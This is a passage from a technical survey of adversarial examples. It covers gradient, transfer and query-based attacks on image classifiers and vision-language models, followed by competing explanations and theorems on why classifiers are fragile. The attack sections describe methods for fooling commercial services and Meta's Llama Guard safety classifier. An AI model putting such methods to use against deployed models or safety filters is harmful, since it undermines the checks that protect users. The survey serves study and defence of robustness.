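A single gradient step that changes the input by 0.004, or one brightness level, is enough to make the network wrong, but a single step of any size almost never produces a particular wrong answer. The L2 version of the attack reached a random target class every time, with an average L2 distance of 0.96 from the original photograph. Spread over the 268,203 numbers in each photograph, that is typically about half a brightness level per number.

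Carlini (2022), in *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, says that the attack was too complicated, because each refinement improved it by about 5 per cent and plain gradient descent already gave a usable attack. He considers projected gradient descent (PGD) better because it is simpler. He thinks the lasting contribution was to base robustness tests on gradient descent when researchers favoured hand-made tricks.

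### Transfer from a substitute model

These attacks need the gradient, which an outsider can't compute without the network's parameters. But an adversarial example made for one classifier often works on another, a property known as transfer. An outsider can therefore make an adversarial example using a substitute model and submit it to the real one.

The example with 10,000 coordinates suggests why a perturbation made for one classifier can also transfer to another. If two teams train classifiers on separate samples of the data, both classifiers will learn to give most coordinates a positive weight, since that is how the signal appears in the data. Subtracting 0.04 from every coordinate of a class +1 input then defeats both. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that this may explain transfer.

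Experiments on handwritten digits fit this explanation. Goodfellow and his co-authors trained twelve networks from different random starting points and combined their answers. The combined answer was wrong on 87.9 per cent of digits when the changes were designed against just one of the networks, and on 91.1 per cent when they were designed against all twelve. In another test, the researchers made adversarial examples for a deep network and gave them to a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time.

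Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that an attacker can build a substitute model without access to the target's training data. They had the target label a small set of images and trained a substitute on these labels. They then moved each image in a direction that strongly affected the substitute's output, had the target label the new images, and trained the substitute again. Repeating this made the substitute's decision boundary resemble the target's with far fewer queries than random images would need.

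Papernot and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained through three companies' online services, which kept the models' internals secret. The MetaMind model misclassified 84.24 per cent of the adversarial examples, the Amazon model 96.19 per cent and the Google model 88.94 per cent. The researchers informed all three companies.

Transfer is less reliable between networks with different designs. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared many transfer attacks under identical conditions. They used 1,000 photographs and a budget of 16/255 in the L-infinity norm, twice the common budget for colour photographs. They made every adversarial example on ResNet-50 and then tested it on other networks. ResNet-50, VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks, which detect local patterns across the image. ViT and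 Swin are vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and relate the patches to each other. The table shows the share of altered images that each network misclassified.

| Attack made on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| FGSM repeated ten times | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
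| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| GRA, a more elaborate gradient attack | 97.5% | 84.6% | 81.9% | 46.3% | 70.9% |

Ten plain steps doubled the error rate on ResNet-50 but were less effective than a single step on every other network, probably because repeated steps exploit details peculiar to ResNet-50. Momentum carries part of each earlier gradient into the next step, which steadies the direction and improves transfer to other networks. Compared with momentum, GRA produced an error rate about two percentage points lower on ResNet-50 but roughly three times as high on ViT.

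The percentages are error rates, so they would include any photograph that a network gets wrong even without an attack. This matters most for the lowest figures, such as the 7.5 per cent for ViT. Wang and colleagues also found that some published attacks did no better than older ones under equal conditions, so success rates from separate papers are hard to compare.

### Searching by queries

An attacker who can submit many inputs may not need a substitute. In a score-based attack, the target returns its score or probability for each class. The attacker tracks the margin, the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) defines success as making this margin negative within a fixed number of queries.

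One approach estimates the gradient. The attacker moves the image a small distance h in a random direction u, queries the target, then moves the image the same distance the other way and queries again. The difference between the two losses, divided by 2h, is the slope in that direction. Averaging over many random directions gives

estimated gradient = average of u × [loss at (x + hu) − loss at (x − hu)] / 2h

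The attacker can use this estimate in PGD in place of the true gradient. Measuring the slope for each coordinate separately would take two queries per coordinate, or more than 300,000 for one step on a 224 by 224 colour image. Sampling random directions gives a rougher estimate but takes far fewer queries. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes an attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service, by attackers who did not know its architecture or training data.

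Random search uses no gradient. The attacker tries a random change within the budget and keeps it only if the margin shrinks. The Square attack, which changes square patches of the image, works this way. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), it often succeeds after a few dozen queries.

A decision-based attack uses only the predicted label. Most small changes leave the label the same, so the attacker usually learns nothing from a query far from the decision boundary. Attackers commonly start with an image that the target already misclassifies and move it towards the original image, staying just on the wrong side of the boundary. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) calls the decision-based setting the most realistic because it requires the least information, but notes that an attack can take tens of thousands of very similar queries.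 These queries may reveal the attacker. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) considers score-based attacks generally stronger and harder to defend against.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. PGD works on it much as it does on an image classifier. The attacker keeps the question fixed, computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the pixels, and changes the image step by step.

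Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, tested two models whose parameters are public, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. Both are older than the leading systems of 2026. The test used 500 questions about everyday photographs, with these results:

| Budget (L-infinity) | LLaVA, correct answers | Llama 3.2 Vision, correct answers |
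|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

These drops are much smaller than those for undefended image classifiers, but the attack was probably weak. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so accuracy under the worst change cannot rise with the budget. Yet Llama's accuracy rose from 33.0 per cent at 8/255 to 37.4 per cent at 128/255. Sampling error, which Fox and colleagues put at 3 to 4 points, could explain part of this rise. At 128/255 an attacker can turn any photograph into a uniform grey rectangle, yet LLaVA answered two-thirds of the questions correctly. Some questions may be easy to guess without the picture, and the scoring accepted partial matches. The loss the paper describes also leaves out the correct answer, so raising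 it does not necessarily make the model's answer wrong.

Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.2 Vision is more robust than LLaVA because its score fell by fewer percentage points under the largest changes. This comparison is doubtful because Llama's score without an attack was far below the 75.2 per cent that Meta reports, a gap that Fox and colleagues attribute mainly to their own set-up. Llama also lost a larger share of its correct answers at a perturbation size of 8/255, about 23 per cent compared with about 10 per cent for LLaVA.

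Fox and colleagues also review earlier work with stronger effects. In 2023, Schlarmann and Hein changed images by at most one brightness step per pixel and could dictate the captions that OpenFlamingo, another open model, produced. That year, Dong and colleagues tested altered images on commercial chatbots whose internals they could not see. The images caused errors in 22 per cent of cases for Google's Bard, 26 per cent for Bing Chat, 45 per cent for GPT-4V and 86 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE Bot. In 2024, Meta evaluated its own Llama Guard 3 Vision, a safety classifier for conversations that include images, and found that PGD at 8/255 raised the classifier's error rate on harmful content from 21 to 70 per cent.

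## Why learned classifiers have this weakness

Attackers can find a change that defeats a classifier without knowing why the classifier is so sensitive to changes that people ignore. Researchers have proposed four main causes: near-linear behaviour in many dimensions, useful but fragile patterns in the training data, interference between features inside a network, and reliance on too small a part of the input. They have not agreed on one, and several could contribute at once.

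### Near-linearity in many dimensions

If small changes add up as the linear argument describes, the change per pixel needed to cause an error should shrink as images gain pixels. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) tested this on image collections designed to isolate the effect of resolution. In one collection, the typical change needed per pixel fell about fourfold as the images grew from 64 to 400 pixels across. The square-root rule from the earlier 10,000-coordinate example suggests a sixfold fall. The result roughly fits the linear argument, but the paper leaves open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images or the networks themselves.

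Other evidence suggests that linearity does not fully explain this weakness. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues point out that some adversarial examples lie where the network is clearly not linear, and that less linear networks have not been more robust.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reviews a geometric explanation that Tanay and Griffin proposed in 2016. Ordinary images fill only a thin sheet in the space of all possible images, and a decision boundary can tilt so that it runs close to this sheet. A short step off the sheet then crosses the boundary. This cannot be the full explanation, because in 2019 Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples on the sheet itself. The 2026 paper's own explanation is that the set of images a network accepts as members of a class has too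 many dimensions.

### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues look for the cause in the training data. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if this number correlates with the right label. It is robust if the correlation holds under the worst change within the budget, and fragile (their term is "non-robust") if an attacker can eliminate or reverse the correlation. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor the outline of a frog over a faint texture that predicts "frog" equally well.

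If this is right, a perturbation that makes a network answer "frog" should contain something that really does help to recognise frogs. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the original images.
2. For each training image they chose a target class and used PGD to change the image until the network gave that answer. The limit was 0.5 in the L2 norm, or about two brightness steps per number.
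3. They labelled the changed image with the target class, so a picture that people see as a cat might have the label "deer".
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these images alone.
5. They tested the new network on unaltered images with their true labels.

In one version they picked the targets at random, and in another they used the next class in the list, so the target for every cat was "deer". They repeated both versions on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad classes such as dog and bird. The table shows accuracy on unaltered test images.

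| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images with true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The next-class version is the stricter test because a network that learned from the visible content of its training images would mislabel clean images, calling a deer a "dog", for example. The new network made this kind of error on only 16.2 per cent of test images and gave the true answer on 43.7 per cent, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing on CIFAR-10.

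As a control, the team used an adversarially trained network, whose answers rarely change under such small perturbations, to make the perturbations. A new network trained on the resulting images gave the true answer on 5.8 per cent of test images and the answer implied by visible content on 65.5 per cent.

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features. For each original photograph, they took an unrelated image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer represented the two similarly. They gave the adjusted image the photograph's label. Ordinary training on the adjusted images produced a network with 85.4 per cent clean accuracy and 48.2 per cent robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.25. Ordinary training on the original photographs gave only 4.5 per cent robust accuracy at that budget, so changing the data alone greatly improved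 robustness.

The fragile-features account also predicts that adversarial examples will transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar fragile features. In a comparison of five network designs, the ones that learned most from the next-class images were also the most vulnerable to adversarial examples made on the original network.

### Leaks, bugs and other objections

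In August 2019 the online journal Distill published several responses to this work. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that the random-target perturbations also contain faint traces of robust features. A linear classifier that used only robust features reached 23.5 per cent accuracy after training on those images, but 6.81 per cent, which is worse than guessing, after training on the next-class images. Goh's result therefore weakens the evidence from the 63.3 per cent figure but not from the 43.7 per cent one.

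In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built perturbations that contain no useful features. Each step of the attack pushed one network towards the target class while keeping ten separately trained networks on the true class. At a budget of 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, the attack succeeded on 98.6 per cent of images, but only 0.8 per cent of the perturbations worked on a newly trained network, compared with 52.1 per cent for ordinary PGD.

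Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with these perturbations. The new network classified only 2.5 per cent of clean images correctly and followed visible content on 75.9 per cent. With ordinary PGD perturbations, the figures were 23.7 and 40.4 per cent. So even ordinary perturbations do not always outweigh visible content. They did in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, which used a different norm and perturbation budget.

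Nakkiran also trained a vulnerable network on data with no fragile features. The network had to tell all-black images from all-white ones. The pixels had slight random noise, and 10 per cent of the examples had wrong labels. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on this task. But a network trained until it fitted 99.9 per cent of the labels, including the wrong ones, failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The same network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data. The cause in this case was overfitting, in which a network shapes its decision boundary to fit errors in its training set.

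In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that such "bugs" exist and say they never meant to blame the data alone. They claim that removing the bugs would leave the fragile features in place. They also answer Eric Wallace's suggestion that the new network merely copies the old one through its labels. The experiment works even when the two networks have different designs, so they argue that any copying must involve features of the images, which is what they hypothesized.

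In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how common the two kinds of perturbation are. Their replication of the CIFAR-10 experiment gave 62.0 per cent for random targets and 33.4 per cent for the next class. They then attacked one network and measured how far each successful perturbation shifted the combined answer of four copies trained from different random starting points. In the table, a perturbation counts as a bug if this shift was less than a tenth of the usual difference between clean images of the two classes.

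| Budget (L-infinity) | Bugs, ordinary training | Bugs, sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Very small perturbations that succeed are mostly bugs, while at the common budget of 8/255 nearly all successful attacks alter features that the copies also use. Bugs are also unstable. When Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured images with perturbations designed not to transfer, the network returned to the right answer about 86 per cent of the time. With ordinary PGD images, it kept giving the wrong answer 95 per cent of the time.

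Sharpness-aware training looks for parameters that keep the loss low even if they change slightly. It removed many of the bugs, but altering the fragile features still took a change of about 0.013 per pixel. Adversarial training raised this figure to about 0.051. Crawford and colleagues note that there is probably no sharp boundary between the two kinds of perturbation.

The attempt to remove fragile features from the data has not held up as well. In the replication, a network trained on the "robust" images kept 42.2 per cent accuracy at 3/255. At 8/255 it kept 2.0 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent for an adversarially trained network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) had already questioned whether fragile features are useful in a wider sense, since useful features should let a network learn good general representations of images.

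Crawford and colleagues argue that the network learned fragile features again because robust features contain them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) had proposed a similar idea, that many fragile features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. If so, nobody can simply filter the fragile features out of a photograph.

### Superposition

A network layer represents an input as a list of numbers, one per unit. Many researchers think each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, so if it stores 100 features, some must overlap, which is called superposition. Superposition works well when few features are present at once, because the overlaps then cause little interference.

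An attacker can make the interference large by changing many features slightly. Suppose the direction for "dog" has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 50 other features. Raising all 50 by 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the network's reading for "dog", although the image looks no more like a dog. The attacker can do the same in later layers, and each layer passes its errors to the next.

Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that adversarial examples are linked to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this by training 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They used data in which each feature was present between 10 and 100 per cent of the time, because a network packs more features into each unit when the features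 are rarer. They then attacked the networks by changing the input by up to 10 per cent of its average size, and used the reconstruction error to measure the attack's success.

Vulnerability rose with the number of features per unit. The correlation was about 0.99 for an attack that Elhage and colleagues designed. A stronger gradient attack showed the same trend, apart from a dip where the features lay in opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, and overlaps between features were on average about half as large as in ordinary networks. However, adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

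The evidence from ResNet18, a real image network, is less direct because nobody can measure its superposition. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. But adversarial training might also make a network's activity easier to rebuild by simplifying it in other ways.

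Gorton and Lewis also counted active features in the last stage of ResNet18. Clean images activated 126 on average and PGD images 351, as expected if the attack works through many overlapping features. However, FGSM images activated only 128. They could not change superposition in ResNet18 and then measure robustness, so they did not show that superposition makes the network vulnerable.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested a network on a classification task with a known right answer for every changed input. The network had to identify the largest of several groups of numbers after passing them through a narrow layer. When this layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples at any perturbation size tested. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded,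 and PGD moved the input close to the direction predicted from how features overlapped in that layer. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random directions score about 0.

The same account explains why attacks transfer between networks in this task. When patterns in the data forced separately trained networks to arrange their features alike, 98 per cent of attacks transferred, compared with 5 per cent when the networks could arrange them differently.

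In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted interference and the side effects of attacks on other classes was 0.89 when the final layer had only two dimensions, but 0.16 when it had ten, enough for all ten classes. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. For example, the linear classifier with 10,000 coordinates computes one score and stores no overlapping features, yet small changes to its input defeat it.

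### The compression account from Iowa

The University of Iowa (2026) announced in February that its researchers had a mathematical explanation for the weakness. In the underlying paper, *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue that networks base their answers on a small part of the information that separates the classes, so an attacker only has to change that part. They call this feature compression, which is different from shrinking a network to save memory or computing time.

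In the simplest case there are d classes with one example each, and each example is a list of d independent numbers from the standard normal distribution. With high probability, any two examples are at least about √(2d) apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest example still gives the right answer after any change smaller than about half that distance. Gao and colleagues compare it with a network that outputs exactly 1 for the right class and 0 for all others on every example. They prove that a change whose size does not grow with d is enough to make this network misclassify. Its robustness can be as low as about 1/√d of the best possible, which is about 1/388 for a 224 by 224 colour image.

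The result follows from requiring an exact fit, which means the score for one class must be 0 on all d − 1 other examples. A linear score can meet this requirement only if it does not vary along any direction those examples span, which leaves one of the d directions. The remaining example has a length of about √d, but its component in that direction is typically only about 1.

The main proofs assume linear networks, random data and an exact fit. One theorem covers 2ᵈ examples in two classes. For non-linear networks, Gao and colleagues assume that the scores are nearly linear close to the input. They get the 1/√d ratio by treating the gradients as random directions, but the gradients of a trained network need not be random.

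The theory predicted that linear networks with 12 input dimensions would average 33% of the best possible robustness, and the measured average was 36%. These averages cover the 18 networks, out of 50 trained, that fitted the data perfectly and behaved as the theory assumes.

The test on photographs is much weaker. Gao and colleagues attacked four pictures of English springer spaniels so that a network would call them Afghan hounds. Their formula implies L2 changes of 2.8 to 7.6, depending on the picture, but the attack found changes of 5.80 to 5.87 for all four. The prediction has the right order of magnitude but does not match the differences between pictures, and the attack may not have found the smallest changes. The best possible classifier for photographs is also unknown, so the paper estimates that classifier's robustness as half the distance between a spaniel picture and the closest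 hound picture.

*Trust but Verify* (2019) proposed an earlier version of the hypothesis, based on a digit classifier's reduction of 784 pixels to 10 outputs. That reduction cannot cause the weakness by itself, since a perfect digit classifier would also reduce 784 pixels to one of ten answers. The later paper makes the hypothesis more precise by attributing the weakness to the angle between the network's gradient and the direction to the nearest example of another class. If the angle is large, the network's answer can change long before the input comes close to the other class.

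Gao and colleagues also argue that the gap between random and worst-case changes does not by itself explain the weakness. In their example, the best classifier also has such a gap, which grows with d at the same rate as the network's, yet the network does worse.

The proofs do not fully support their claim to have found the root cause. In the example with 10,000 coordinates, the most accurate classifier uses every coordinate equally and is still easy to defeat, because the two classes lie close together. A short version of the Iowa work has a more cautious title, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*.

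### Which explanations can be true together

Near-linearity and fragile features are compatible explanations. In the 10,000-coordinate example, each coordinate is a useful but fragile feature, and the classifier adds them up. Superposition can be compatible with both. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations teach a new network to classify clean images because the perturbations contain combinations of useful features that interfere with one another. Gao and colleagues allow that a fragile feature may be a compressed part of a robust one.

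Researchers disagree about the main cause. Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility largely to patterns in the data. Stevinson and colleagues attribute it to how a network stores a feature, so the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another. Gao and colleagues also attribute it to the network, but specifically to the directions the network uses to tell classes apart.

Nakkiran's test can distinguish fragile features from bugs, because a new network trained on perturbed images learns to classify clean images only if the perturbations contain useful features. Fragile features and superposition would both let a new network learn from ordinary perturbations, and in both cases those perturbations would also fool other networks, so the test cannot tell these two explanations apart.

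A more decisive experiment would remove the interference from a large image network while leaving its training data and clean accuracy unchanged. If superposition is the main cause, most small perturbations should stop working. If fragile features are the main cause, perturbations should still work and transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them should recognise clean images. Under the compression account, robustness should improve only if the network's gradients turn towards the nearest examples of other classes, which researchers could measure in the same experiment. Gorton and Lewis had no way to control superposition in a real network, and Stevinson and colleagues controlled it directly only at the final layer.

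## Whether any classifier could avoid it

The explanations so far concern how networks learn and store features, so a better design might remove the weakness. In 2018 three research groups proved theorems that cover every classifier, whatever its design, as long as the inputs meet certain conditions. The simplest version of the argument has four steps:

1. The classifier gets some small share of inputs wrong.
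2. The inputs spread out over a space with many dimensions.
3. In such a space, almost every point lies close to any set that is not extremely small.
4. Almost every input therefore lies close to an error.

### Small sets on a large sphere

The third step is false in everyday space. Suppose a classifier labels points on a globe of radius 1 and errs only in a cap around the north pole that covers 1 per cent of the surface. The average distance along the surface from a random point to the cap is about 1.37.

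On a sphere of radius 1 in 150,528 dimensions, one for each number in a 224 by 224 colour image, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√150,528, or 0.0026. Each coordinate follows almost exactly a normal distribution with mean 0 and this standard deviation. A point's height above the equator is one of its coordinates, so the cap that contains 1 per cent of the sphere starts 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of 2.33 × 0.0026, or about 0.006. Most points lie very near the equator, so on average a point has to move only about 0.006 to reach an error. By comparison, two random points on the sphere are about √2, or 1.41, apart, as *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes.

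For a given error rate, the average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest error is greatest when the errors form a cap. This is an isoperimetric inequality, related to the rule that a circle has the shortest boundary of any shape with a given area. On this sphere, that average distance is at most about 0.006 for any classifier with a 1 per cent error rate, however its errors are arranged. The table gives the limit for other error rates.

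| Error rate | Largest average distance, 500 dimensions | Largest average distance, 150,528 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.010 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 | 0.012 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.27 | 0.015 |

Making the classifier ten million times as accurate moves the errors only about two and a half times as far away.

### The theorems of 2018

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved this limit for the task of telling points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3. The theorem assumes that the points cover the inner sphere evenly, and it assumes nothing about the classifier except that it makes some errors there.

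"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network trained on 50 million points to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. The network made no errors on 20 million test points. An attack that could only move points along the sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The attack found no errors with fewer than 100 dimensions.

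The theorem does not constrain a classifier that makes no errors, and such a classifier exists for this task. It measures a point's distance from the centre and answers "inner" if that distance is below 1.15, so no change smaller than 0.15 can make it misclassify a point. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose design can represent this rule exactly. With unlimited training points, it learned a perfect solution. With one million points, its estimated error rate was far below one in a billion, but it still had adversarial examples.

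Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, dropped the requirement that the classifier makes errors. They treated the inputs classified as anything other than a given class as the set to reach. If this set fills at least half the space, almost every point lies close to it. Their theorem for images covers all inputs with values between 0 and 1, which form a cube. A random input from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

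1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density of the class compared with inputs spread evenly over the cube. This formula includes a correction to the exponent from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*.

If two classes each fill half the cube evenly, U is 2, and for at least 98.6 per cent of inputs some change with an L2 size of 1 alters the answer. Spread evenly over 150,528 dimensions, that change is 0.0026 per number, less than one brightness step.

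The theorem is much weaker for the L-infinity norm, which most experiments use. Suppose the right answer depends only on whether one pixel value is above 0.5. An L2 change of just over 0.5 is always enough to change the answer, but all of it has to go into that one value. With the usual limit of 8/255 per value, an attacker can change the answer for only about 6 per cent of evenly spread images.

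In this example the true label changes along with the classifier's answer, so the changed input is not an error under the error-region definition. A theorem that covers even perfect classifiers can only show that the decision boundary is nearby. Whether crossing it produces an error depends on where the true boundary between the classes lies.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, made a different assumption about the data. They supposed that a smooth generator produces the images from d independent, normally distributed random numbers. Smooth here means that moving those numbers by a distance t changes the image by at most L × t, for some constant L. If no class contains more than half the images, the share of images on which a change of size η can alter the answer is at least

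1 − √(π/2) × e^(−(η/L)²/2)

For η = 2L this share is 83 per cent. If L is 1 and images have a typical size of √d, a change of size 2L is about 20 per cent of the image's size for d = 100 and 2 per cent for d = 10,000. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that two classifiers which nearly always agree must share many of their adversarial perturbations, which is consistent with the finding that attacks transfer between networks.

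One estimate of the limit for CIFAR-10 used a trained generator that made each image from 100 random numbers. By this estimate, changes of at most 10 per cent of an image's size would make any classifier fail on a quarter of the images. An ordinary network failed on a quarter of images at 0.02 per cent, and an adversarially trained one at 0.2 per cent. Even the second network was therefore about 50 times less robust than the limit allows.

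### Networks with random weights

Later theorems show that a network can be fragile before any training. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proved that a convolutional network with random weights can usually be made to change its answer by altering the input by about 1/√d of its size. Earlier papers had shown this for fully connected networks, where d is the length of the whole input.

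In a convolutional network, d is the number of values at each position. A colour photograph has only three values per pixel, so the theorem gives no useful limit for a network that reads the pixels directly. The theorem also doesn't cover trained networks, because their weights are no longer random.

### Whether real images are spread out

Most points in the cube of possible images look like television static. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so photographs occupy a tiny part of the cube. If a class occupies a small enough region, U becomes so large that the formula of Shafahi and colleagues gives a negative probability and therefore sets no limit.

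*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) makes this objection precise with two theorems. The first shows that concentration is necessary. If a classifier has an error rate of at most δ under every L2 change up to ε, then at least one class must have at least a fraction 1 − δ of its inputs in a region whose volume is at most a constant times e^(−nε), where n is the number of dimensions. The second shows that a robust classifier exists if each class concentrates in its own region and the regions are more than 2ε apart. This classifier gives every input within ε of a region that region's label.

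They illustrate this on the sphere, where the first argument seemed to rule out robustness. Class 1 lies within a distance of 0.1 of a point P. Its inputs are equally likely to be at any distance in that range, so they are packed more tightly towards P. Class 2 covers the rest of the sphere evenly. A flat boundary at a distance of 0.1 from P separates the classes perfectly, and a change of 0.01 can push only a tenth of class 1 across it. In many dimensions, nearly all of class 2 is about 1.57 from P, far from the boundary. If the classes are equally common, the robust accuracy is therefore about 95 per cent.

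*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* tested for concentration in three image collections (vegetable seeds, food and AI-generated pictures). It measured the volume of the smallest box, aligned with the main directions of variation, that contained every image of a class. For images of 96 by 96 pixels, the average volume was between e^(−2.27n) and e^(−2.91n), with n = 27,648. With classes this concentrated, the formula for the cube gives a limit only when the mean squared change per number exceeds about 0.7. Painting any image a uniform mid-grey requires a mean squared change of at most 0.25, so the theorem gives no limit for small changes.

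The measured volumes may be too low, because most of the images were altered copies of a much smaller set of originals. The measurement also leaves out the distance between classes. Pal and colleagues' positive result depends on that distance, and nobody knows how to measure it reliably for photographs. The measurement therefore removes the proof that robust classifiers are impossible, but it does not prove that they exist.

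In practice, networks still became easier to attack as image resolution increased. This held in all three image collections, even though the researchers picked the most robust of 16 combinations of network and defence at each resolution.

This trend does not necessarily apply to every classifier. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged images of digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that the best possible classifier for the large digits is exactly as robust, per pixel, as the best one for the small digits. Ordinary networks did worse on the large digits, which they attribute to training. A classifier for large photographs could first shrink them by averaging blocks of pixels, which would keep the robustness of the smaller network but lose some accuracy.

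Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 numbers each. Both sets have ten classes, but classifiers for the photographs were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They conclude that the variety of images within a class affects vulnerability more than the number of dimensions does.

Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap between theory and practice on ordinary handwritten digits. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1 per cent of the digits but was an average L2 distance of 6.59 from a random digit. A real network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent had errors at an average distance of 1.3. A theorem based on the error rate alone therefore cannot explain why the network's errors were so close. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise concludes that the geometry of the sphere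 alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

### An argument from random noise

The geometric argument can also work without any assumption about photographs, because random noise spreads in every direction. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies an isoperimetric inequality for normally distributed points to noisy copies of an image. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per number and the classifier gets 1 per cent of the noisy copies wrong. At least half of the copies then lie within an L2 distance of 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, of an input the classifier gets wrong, while the noise itself has an L2 size of about 39.

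This result applies to noisy copies of a photograph, not the original, and it gives a small distance only when noise causes errors reasonably often. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, found that this condition often fails. Their attacks on ResNet-50 succeeded for 94.2 per cent of test photographs. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of these photographs, up to ten times as large as the adversarial one, and for 97.5 per cent of the photographs none of the random changes caused an error.

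If the boundary near an image is flat, a random change ten times as large as the adversarial change typically moves the image only about a fortieth of the way to the boundary, because almost all of the movement is in other directions. Sutton and colleagues proved that the chance of a random change crossing the boundary falls exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### People as an existence proof

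People recognise photographs despite changes that make networks misclassify them. Pal and colleagues take this as evidence that a robust classifier for photographs exists, and therefore that photographs are concentrated enough to allow one. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision is robust, no smooth generator with very many random inputs can describe natural images.

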